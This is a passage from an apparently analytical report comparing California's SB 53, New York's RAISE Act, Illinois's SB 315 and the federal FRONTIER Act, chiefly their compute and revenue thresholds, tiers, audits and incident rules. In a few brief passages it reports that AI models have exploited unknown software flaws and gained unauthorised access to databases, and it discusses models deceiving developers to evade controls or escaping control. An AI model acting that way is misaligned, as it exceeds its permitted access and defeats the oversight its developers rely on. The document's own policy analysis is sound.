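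Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, as the drug-design tool MegaSyn had shown. But that is a reason to widen the law or add a second measure, not to leave the largest models unregulated in the meantime. His complaint about settings suggests a law based on how models are used. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. An industry that wanted fewer rules would hardly have welcomed the broader law that Newsom's reasoning implied.

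### Compute as a proxy for danger

In his veto message, the governor asked whether a law should rely on cost and compute or instead evaluate a system's actual risks, a question researchers were also debating.

Heim and Koessler's case for compute begins with scaling laws. Researchers have found that as a developer trains a model with more compute, the model's errors in predicting its data fall along a fairly smooth curve. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them and because more people rely on them. Each step is only a tendency, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

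They prefer compute mainly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it cheaply before training, and a cloud company can confirm it without learning how the model works. Since compute costs money, a high threshold applies only to developers with large budgets. They also think a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute will usually get a weaker, and so less dangerous, model. They want compute to serve only as a first filter, but they would let some precautionary safeguards depend on it, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

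Their argument is weakest on what happens after the main training run, known as pre-training. They would leave later fine-tuning out of the count because it typically takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training and because companies repeat it many times. Yet they also report that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a count that excludes this work will miss much of what makes a model capable.

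According to Heim and Koessler, Hooker (2024) doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. They reply that she overlooks the limited role such thresholds should have and misdescribes the laws that use them. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that compute is crude, since a first filter can be crude if a closer look follows. It is a weaker answer to the warning about obsolescence, because a dangerous model that the filter misses won't get that closer look.

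Caputo explains how obsolescence could happen. For several years developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training. This suited regulators because the runs needed scarce chips and energy that governments could track, scaling laws roughly predicted what each run would produce, and only a few rich companies could afford one. By early 2025, however, leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, perhaps because they were short of good data. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, of which leading models used about 15 trillion.

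These figures don't show that pre-training had reached a limit. A developer that increased both its data and its model's parameters twentyfold would need 400 times the compute, so cost might well have stopped it before a shortage of data did. Caputo relies on press reports for the claim that companies were already having difficulty, and acknowledges that other observers disagreed.

The stronger part of Caputo's argument concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to good results. A law can count the compute used in this step as training compute, but not the compute used later to answer users. If these methods replace ever-larger pre-training runs, Caputo expects more companies to reach the frontier by different routes.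 Regulators could then no longer find all of these companies by watching for the biggest training runs.

Later evidence partly supports this. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which the company had released earlier that year. GPT-5 was the more capable model, so a regulator that ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order. It would still have identified OpenAI, which is all that a first filter of companies needs to do. The finding is a bigger problem for a law that attaches duties to each model above a fixed amount of compute, because a developer's best model could be below the threshold while its weaker predecessor is above it. However, the evidence covers only one pair of models from one company, and both compute figures are estimates.

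Both sides' claims have since become harder to test. The leading closed models of 2026 lack published compute estimates, and their developers keep the parameters private. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, written after Illinois passed its law in July 2026, reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of that year was 24 models. Without the developers' figures, an outsider can't tell whether the forecast was too high or the count too low. Heim and Koessler are right that cloud companies could verify compute, but someone would have to ask them to. SB 1047 would have put some duties on operators of very large computing clusters, but the law California eventually passed puts none on them.

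### What the governor's experts advised

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced an expert review of frontier models, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It sorted thresholds into four classes by what they measure: the developer (headcount or revenue), the resources used to develop the model (money, data or compute), the model itself (test results) or the model's impact (number of users).

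Part of the problem with SB 1047's compute and cost tests was that both measured how much a developer had put into a training run. The cost test reduced the number of companies covered, but added almost no information about how dangerous their models were.

The group's main advice was to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can use revenue or headcount. One that wants to prevent misuse should use the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and one that worries about disruption to society should use the number of people using a model. Legislatures must also consider how early a developer can know the measure's value, how hard it is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. A rule about training data, for example, is of little use if developers learn only after release that it applies to them.

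The group objected to general measures of company size and also advised against using compute alone. Models for text, images and other material need very different amounts of compute, and the total doesn't show how a developer distributes its model or who relies on it. If lawmakers use compute at all, the group preferred it as a first filter that is easy to apply. It considered test results and impact more promising, but it wasn't clear which tests were reliable. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to change a threshold's number and to replace the measure itself when it stops working.

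### SB 53: two tiers above one compute line

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, reached the governor three months later. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was much lighter than SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties before training. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds that it also dropped the annual audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties calculated as a percentage of compute cost. An earlier version of SB 53 had included audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the new profession of AI auditors time to grow.

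The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and drops the $100 million cost test. Anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The two tiers have these duties:

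| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish basic facts about it | Also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
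| The company's own use of its models | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Say nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Also say nothing materially false or misleading about compliance with the framework |
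| Employees who work on safety risks | Do not silence or punish them for reporting dangers; tell them their rights | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the internal reporting channel as a duty of all frontier developers, but the statute requires it only of the upper tier, large frontier developers.

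SB 53 still applies only to developers of very large models, the feature Newsom had criticised a year earlier. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require another law. But the duties are now much lighter, so a mistaken threshold burdens a harmless developer far less. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the duties are close to what Heim and Koessler had in mind for a first filter.

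The revenue test is harder to reconcile with the experts' advice, because revenue measures a company's general size. The test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it leaves out large firms that are only experimenting with AI. But it still puts a small company with a risky model in the lighter tier.

#### The release report and the framework

The basic report gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. It doesn't cover the model's dangers, so a developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to disclose whether it tested the model's ability to help make a weapon.

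Large developers must explain in their framework how they deal with "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Developers decide for themselves what level of ability is dangerous and which safeguards it requires. Once they have published the framework, they can be fined for not following it.

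This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives a developer a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small relative to the revenue of the companies that can incur it. It is 0.0025 per cent of annual revenue for Developer A, which takes in $40 billion a year, compared with up to 3 per cent under the EU AI Act.

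#### Incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's parameters or the loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. It must report a model's deceiving it to get around controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters if nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows.

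The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may not qualify. The Act still preserves that engineer's right under general California law to report violations of the law, including SB 53, but protection is weakest when a danger breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had identified this gap and suggested that lawmakers consider covering a broader range of conduct.

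The whistleblower rules go further than the rest of the Act by covering risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Covered employees can also sue the company for retaliation, whereas only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations of the safety duties. Employee lawsuits are the Act's main form of enforcement against developers below the revenue threshold.

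### Counting fine-tuning, and reviewing the definitions

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. This is broader than the count Heim and Koessler proposed, and it suits reasoning models better. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the Act applies. The Act would not apply if only pre-training counted. It has no separate fine-tuning threshold like the one in SB 1047, and no detailed rules on synthetic data and discarded experiments like those the European Commission has published.

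A developer that crosses the threshold once remains a frontier developer, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. But most of its duties apply only to frontier models. If its next model is more capable but uses only 9 × 10^25 operations, the developer doesn't have to publish a release report for that model. The comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggested this problem.

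By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider thresholds in federal and international rules, and whether a developer can tell before training that the Act will apply. It should also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. These criteria closely resemble those in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

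The department can only recommend changes to the numbers, and the legislature has to pass a new law to make them. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold by regulation, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. Requiring a new law makes it harder for officials to expand the rules without a vote, but the numbers may stay in place long after the department has found them out of date. Unlike the dollar figures in SB 1047, the $500 million revenue threshold does not rise with inflation, so its real value will fall each year until the legislature acts.

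### The first year

According to Broadband Breakfast, Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for a month, though he thought audits might return under the next governor. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, had not released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime.

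*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, is the fullest review of SB 53's first year. Several of its writers, including the lead writer, Scott Singer, had worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, so they know the law's reasoning well but are not detached from it. They describe SB 53 chiefly as a way to produce evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, public bodies check the claims, and later laws can build on the findings.

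More than a year after Newsom signed the Act, Ziosi and colleagues still list basic choices that California has to make as it implements the law, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information. They also want California to strengthen the system for outside evaluation and to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

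This last point is pressing because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The Act does not automatically require a developer to report such a break-in. The state may never receive a report if nobody is injured, the damage is well below the catastrophic level, and the model has not deceived its developer in the way the Act describes.

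Large developers show some sign of having adjusted to the law. Mondaq's article on Illinois reports that OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. Publishing a framework does not show that a company's models are safer. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027 and will be anonymous and aggregated. They may show how many incidents occurred, but probably not whether developers in the two tiers behave differently.

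### The four developers under SB 53

Developer A has $40 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, so it is a large frontier developer subject to every duty in the Act. SB 1047 would also have covered it.

C has no duties under SB 53 unless the legislature changes the law. It used 8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. SB 53 has no rule that adds a teacher model's compute to that of the model distilled from it. Even the tenfold correction that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would bring C to only 8 × 10^25. The Commission could designate C's model under the EU AI Act if tests showed it to be dangerous, but no California official has that power under SB 53.

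Whether D is a frontier developer depends on how one reads the Act's definitions. D used 10^24 operations to fine-tune another company's model to write product descriptions. The finished model is a frontier model because its total compute, including the original training run, is 2.01 × 10^26 operations. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and D itself used only a hundredth of that amount. The more natural reading is that D is not a frontier developer, though someone could object that the Act's counting rule includes the original run without specifying who must have carried it out. If D is a frontier developer, its $300 billion in retail revenue puts it in the upper tier, and it needs a framework for catastrophic risk.

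The change from cost to revenue matters most for B, which trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that compute would cost about $277 million, so under SB 1047 B would have had the same duties as A. Under SB 53, B is a frontier developer but not a large one, because it has no revenue. It must report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect its safety employees' rights. It doesn't have to write a framework or publish any assessment of its model's dangers. If it has not released the model to outsiders, it doesn't have to publish the basic report either. The Act's civil penalties do not apply to B, although the Act leaves remedies under other laws intact.

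Treating B lightly has some justification, since revenue is easy to establish from a company's accounts and a laboratory with nothing to sell probably has few users who could misuse its model. But some of the risks the Act addresses don't require any customers. Thieves can steal the parameters of an unreleased model, and a model can get round its developer's controls during internal use. B can also afford to prepare for these risks, since it has already spent $3 billion.

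The revenue test's treatment of B also fits poorly with the Act's stated aims. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but B trains at the frontier. When the Department of Technology reviews the definition of a large frontier developer, it must consider whether the definition applies to "well-resourced frontier developers", and B has more resources than its revenue reflects. The department could recommend a test based on spending or on money raised from investors.

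Until then, B's tier depends on its revenue and on who controls it. If B had $600 million in revenue in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, no matter how widely people had used its model. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue controlled B, the Act would count that revenue and B would already be a large frontier developer. The Act would not count the revenue of an investor that held a minority stake and had no control over B.

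## New York and Illinois: a spending test replaced, and audits for the largest developers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, nine months after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which had a very similar threshold. According to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary, Democrats in the state Assembly voted for the bill 95 to 0 and Republicans 24 to 22. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewritten RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps very little of the original text.

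### The bill of June 2025

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) put duties only on "large developers". A large developer had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A frontier model took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. As in SB 1047, developers would have priced the compute at average cloud rates when training began. Only the final training run counted, which excluded wages, data and failed experiments.

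Anyone who had trained one such model had already spent more than $100 million, so for most developers the condition on total spending added nothing. It mattered only for distilled models, because a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speeds used in the background section, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twenty-eighth of 10^26.

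Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators multiply a distilled model's compute by up to ten. New York's bill instead gave a distilled model the same status as its teacher, the larger model it learned from, if the two had "similar or equivalent capabilities". This condition tracks risk more closely than a fixed multiplier, because it excludes a small model that learned little from its teacher. But the bill did not say how to test for similarity. A company that distilled another developer's model would also have had to find out whether the teacher's training had cost more than $100 million, and developers rarely disclose that figure.

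A newcomer that came close to the frontier by distillation would usually have stayed outside the law, despite the distillation clause. Developer C is an example. Its 8 × 10^24 operations would cost about $11 million, so its model was a frontier model if its teacher was one and the two were similar in ability. But C had not spent $100 million on such models, so it was not a large developer and had no duties. It would have had to distil ten models of that size to become one. The clause mostly affected companies that had already trained a very large model, because smaller models distilled from it would have needed the same safety measures.

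The bill would have treated Developer B much more strictly than SB 53 does. B's compute cost about $277 million, so B would have been a large developer whatever its revenue. Before deploying its model, it would have had to publish a safety and security protocol, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a model's unsupervised criminal conduct. If the model still posed an unreasonable risk, B could not have deployed it. Deployment included a developer's own use of the model for anything other than training, testing or legal compliance, so B would have had these duties even with no customers.

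### What Hochul's amendment changed

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that Hochul made such changes a condition of her approval on 19 December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original bill, introduced them on 8 January and that Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. National Law Review attributes the revenue threshold to her negotiations, which sought a common benchmark with California.

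The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with definitions taken almost word for word from SB 53, including its two tiers and its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

The final law omits both the distillation clause and the $100 million compute test, so C has no duties, as in California, however capable its model is. A National Law Review article written before the legislature passed the amendment had predicted that both would remain alongside the new revenue test.

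Under the June bill, accredited colleges and universities were not large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amended Act exempts such research from all its duties, but only at institutions in New York State. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to New York's universities. The exemption matters more now that the threshold is based on revenue, because a big private university can take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If such a university in Massachusetts trained a model above 10^26 operations and released it in New York, it would be in the upper tier, while a New York university doing the same research would be exempt. Few universities are likely to train such a model soon, because the compute alone would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour.

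The amended Act also drops a clause from the June bill under which a company that bought the full rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. It defines frontier developers by who did the training, so a company that bought a finished model, without buying the company that trained it, would apparently not become a frontier developer.

The amendment to the RAISE Act left the core transparency requirements largely intact, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds, but it removed the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk and the general duty to have appropriate safeguards. It also narrowed incident reporting. The June bill covered the theft of a model's parameters if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, while the amended Act, like SB 53, covers a theft only if it leads to death or bodily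 injury.

Morrison Foerster also describes the revenue test as narrowing the upper tier. The test does so for companies like B, but it can widen the tier for companies with high revenue. When cloud prices fall to $1.30 per chip-hour, a run of just over 10^26 operations costs about $90 million. A company with $40 billion in revenue whose only large model came from that run would have had no duties under the June bill, but has all of them under the amended Act.

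### Registration in New York

Unlike California's Act, the amended Act requires large frontier developers to register. They must have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did in the previous five years. A public company must list only owners of 50 per cent or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands.

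The department divides the cost of running the scheme pro rata among the large frontier developers. The Act sets no fixed fee and no formula for calculating each share. Since there are few large frontier developers, each one's bill could depend heavily on how many others register. A company that fails to file, or files false information, can be fined $1,000 a day and charged what it owes. The Act sets no filing date earlier than 1 January 2027.

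The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. This partly addresses the "null compliance" that California's experts described, because anyone can check whether a company has registered. But the list covers only the upper tier, so B would not appear on it.

The office can also make rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting requirements. It has no express power to change the compute or revenue figures. From 2028 it must produce an annual report, which can recommend changes to the Act, but these would take effect only if the legislature passed them.

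### Illinois adds an audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and closely follows New York's registration scheme, including a drafting error. Both laws penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but neither defines that term.

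| | RAISE bill, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| Lighter tier | None | Other developers above 10^26 operations | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| Distilled models | Separate test at $5 million in compute | No separate test | No separate test |
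| Academic research | Exempt | Exempt at New York institutions | No exemption |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million; $30 million | $1 million; $3 million | $1 million; $3 million |

The Illinois duties start in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Registration and the whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and large developers need a frontier AI framework and an audit from 1 January 2028. Yet the release reports that large developers publish during 2027 must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Companies that already have a framework for California can use that one.

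#### What the auditor checks

Each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to conduct an audit. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

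The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, release reports and public statements, describes any material departures from them, and assesses the company's internal controls. Because the Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, an auditor could find that a developer had skipped a test it had promised to run. But the Act does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough. A developer with a vague framework may therefore get a clean report more easily than one that made precise promises.

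Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both can request access to the report, but the Act still lets the developer redact trade secrets and security details, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the evidence.

Illinois requires audits from 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned audit clause would have, and it isn't clear how many suitable auditors there will be by then. The audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the law names none for AI safety and creates no body to write them or to license auditors.

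#### The 90 days for a new large developer

A company that becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before its duty to hire an auditor begins. If B had $600 million in revenue in 2027, it would enter the upper tier on 1 January 2028, and that duty would begin on 31 March. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

The 90 days do not apply to the other duties, so B would need its framework and registration on 1 January. A company that can see its sales growing through the year can manage this, but it is harder for one that changes owner. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought B in June 2028, B would enter the upper tier on the day of the sale, because the buyer would become its affiliate. B would have to plan its framework as part of the takeover.

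#### What remains for smaller frontier developers

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have much the same duties in Illinois and New York as in California. These include issuing a basic release report and avoiding misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The normal deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois also forbids these developers to silence or punish safety employees who report dangers, while New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules.

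Enforcement against these companies is weaker than in California. In both states the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and both Acts state that they create no right for private parties to sue. Under SB 53 a safety employee can sue over retaliation, but in Illinois the same employee would have to rely on other law, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act. If B failed to report an incident, neither Act would provide for a fine.

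#### Fine-tuning under the two laws

Developer D, the retailer, used 10^24 operations to fine-tune a published model. Its position is the same in New York as in California because the definitions match. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine interprets the New York law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. Fine-tuning is not on that list, so D's exclusion depends on the words "has used, or intends to use", as it does under SB 53.

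Illinois leaves out those words. It covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold, and it counts the original training run and later fine-tuning. The natural reading still excludes D, but a lawyer would have more room to argue that D is covered. If that argument succeeded, D's retail revenue would put it in the upper tier, and D, which uses AI to write product descriptions, would need an annual audit of how it manages catastrophic risk.

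### Three laws, largely one text

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This description is accurate for large frontier developers but too broad for those below the revenue threshold, because none of the three states requires them to write a framework. Beyond these shared requirements, New York and Illinois require registration, and Illinois requires audits.

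The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three laws were intentionally coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adding audits. The near-identical wording makes coordination, or at least copying, very likely. But the laws overlap more than the paper suggests, because California already required incident reports and Illinois repeats most of what the other two states require.

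*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York followed this pattern in amending a single bill, and according to the amended Act's findings, the major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily. Illinois is a partial exception because its audit requirement goes further than either of the laws it drew on. So far, states have added duties for the largest developers but have not changed the definition of that group.

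### Training spending and revenue as thresholds

New York's lawmakers replaced a test based on compute spending with one based on the whole company's revenue. Compute spending tracks risk more closely, because a costly training run usually produces a capable model, even if nobody buys it. Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply. It also gives a rough indication of how many people use the company's products, but only if the revenue comes from AI.

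The spending and revenue tests also differ in timing. Under the June bill, a developer could estimate its position before training by multiplying the chip-hours it planned to use by the cloud price on the first day of training. Total spending never falls, so a company that crossed the threshold would have stayed above it. Annual revenue, however, is certain only after the year ends. If a laboratory releases its first product in March and earns $2 billion by December, it remains in the lighter tier for those ten months, when its user base may be growing fastest. Revenue can also fall, and the company then leaves the upper tier the following January.

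Revenue is easier to establish than compute cost, since companies already calculate it for their accounts. The June bill would have let developers estimate their own compute costs, as long as the estimates were reasonable. It did require them to use market prices, so a laboratory that got discounted computing from an investor would have had to count it at the full rate.

The revenue test counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A large group therefore can't avoid the upper tier by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. The June bill had no such clause. It defined a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so officials might have added up the spending of two related companies, but only by showing that the companies were working together.

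Each test also misses different developers. The revenue test leaves B in the lighter tier despite its $277 million training run, along with any other laboratory funded by investors rather than sales. The compute-spending test misses companies that train efficiently, including very rich ones, and will miss more of them as computing gets cheaper. Inflation and growing AI sales, by contrast, will carry more developers past the revenue test's fixed $500 million threshold. A law that applied the heaviest duties to any frontier developer that met either test would cover both B and the rich company with the $90 million run. It would still miss C, which has $200 million in revenue and spent $11 million on compute, unless it also had a distillation clause that applied without a $100 million minimum.

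## The federal bills: tiers by revenue and spending

In July 2025, two months before California enacted SB 53, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress a year later, adopts part of their idea. It covers developers based on training compute, then sorts them into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending.

### The case for covering companies

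Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a regulator who examines models one at a time can miss dangers that arise when a developer uses them together. In their example, a developer's more capable model can act on its own but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, while its weaker model has that knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but the pair could be dangerous. Dozens of small models working in parallel may also pose as much danger as one large model, even though each took far less compute to train.

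Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a model-based law has to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring a safety report for every small change would be unworkable, but a loose definition would let important changes go unreported. They suggest that a covered developer should instead report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and disclose any big decision it makes in between. The law would then not need to define when a changed model counts as new.

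These arguments are about what duties a law should impose. They don't settle which developers should have those duties, because a law can use a compute threshold to select developers and then regulate the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

Their case for a spending threshold is narrower. They consider training compute an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, and they expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the technology. Legislators could then revise the threshold less often and follow the changes more easily. Their argument is plausible, but they give no figures to support it, and an investor-funded laboratory like Developer B can build a frontier model within a few years of its founding.

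### Three hard cases for a spending threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording sets the threshold at $1 billion of actual or planned spending in a year. It counts only work on models that are trained on large and varied data and are meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the typical human level. They offer this as an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine two measures. In a draft statute of his own, Ball instead applied one section to developers with an average of at least 25 million monthly users in the United States.

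The sample wording works well for a large company that does little frontier work. Developer D has $300 billion in retail revenue, but neither sales nor spending on narrow tools, such as demand-forecasting software, counts. Fine-tuning its model cost D about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company that spends heavily on both narrow and general AI is harder to classify, because it would have to separate the two in its accounts and would have an incentive to label as much spending as possible as narrow.

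Under a spending threshold, a small company with a dangerous model stays outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They reply that the law would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, some of them unfamiliar. For the models behind the frontier, they admit they have no very good answer. A separate regime might work if only a few companies built the risky models. They also consider restricting who may possess and use powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that such restrictions would work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about investing in critical infrastructure so that it can withstand attacks. A spending threshold therefore can't be a country's only protection against a model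 like Developer C's.

A developer could also split itself up to stay below the threshold. If a company that spends $1.8 billion a year on frontier research divided the work equally among three subsidiaries, each would spend $600 million, and the sample wording has no clause that counts related companies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that existing law already has ways to deal with such arrangements. Courts can disregard a company's separate existence when its owners abuse it, several firms can be treated as a single employer under labour law, and banking regulators look at who controls whom. They also expect any evasion to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

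They are probably right about crude cases, but lawsuits take time, and a clause that counts affiliates, as SB 53's does, would prevent most of the disputes. Even that clause would not cover a genuine spin-off, in which researchers leave a large laboratory to start their own company. The new company has their knowledge, but their former employer's spending does not count toward its total, so the law does not apply to it until it plans to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

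### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, with four other members from both parties. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), it grew out of a broader package called the Great American AI Act. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law and would not sit again until after the November midterm elections. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted a bill of their own on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's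 *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets these tiers:

| Tier | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
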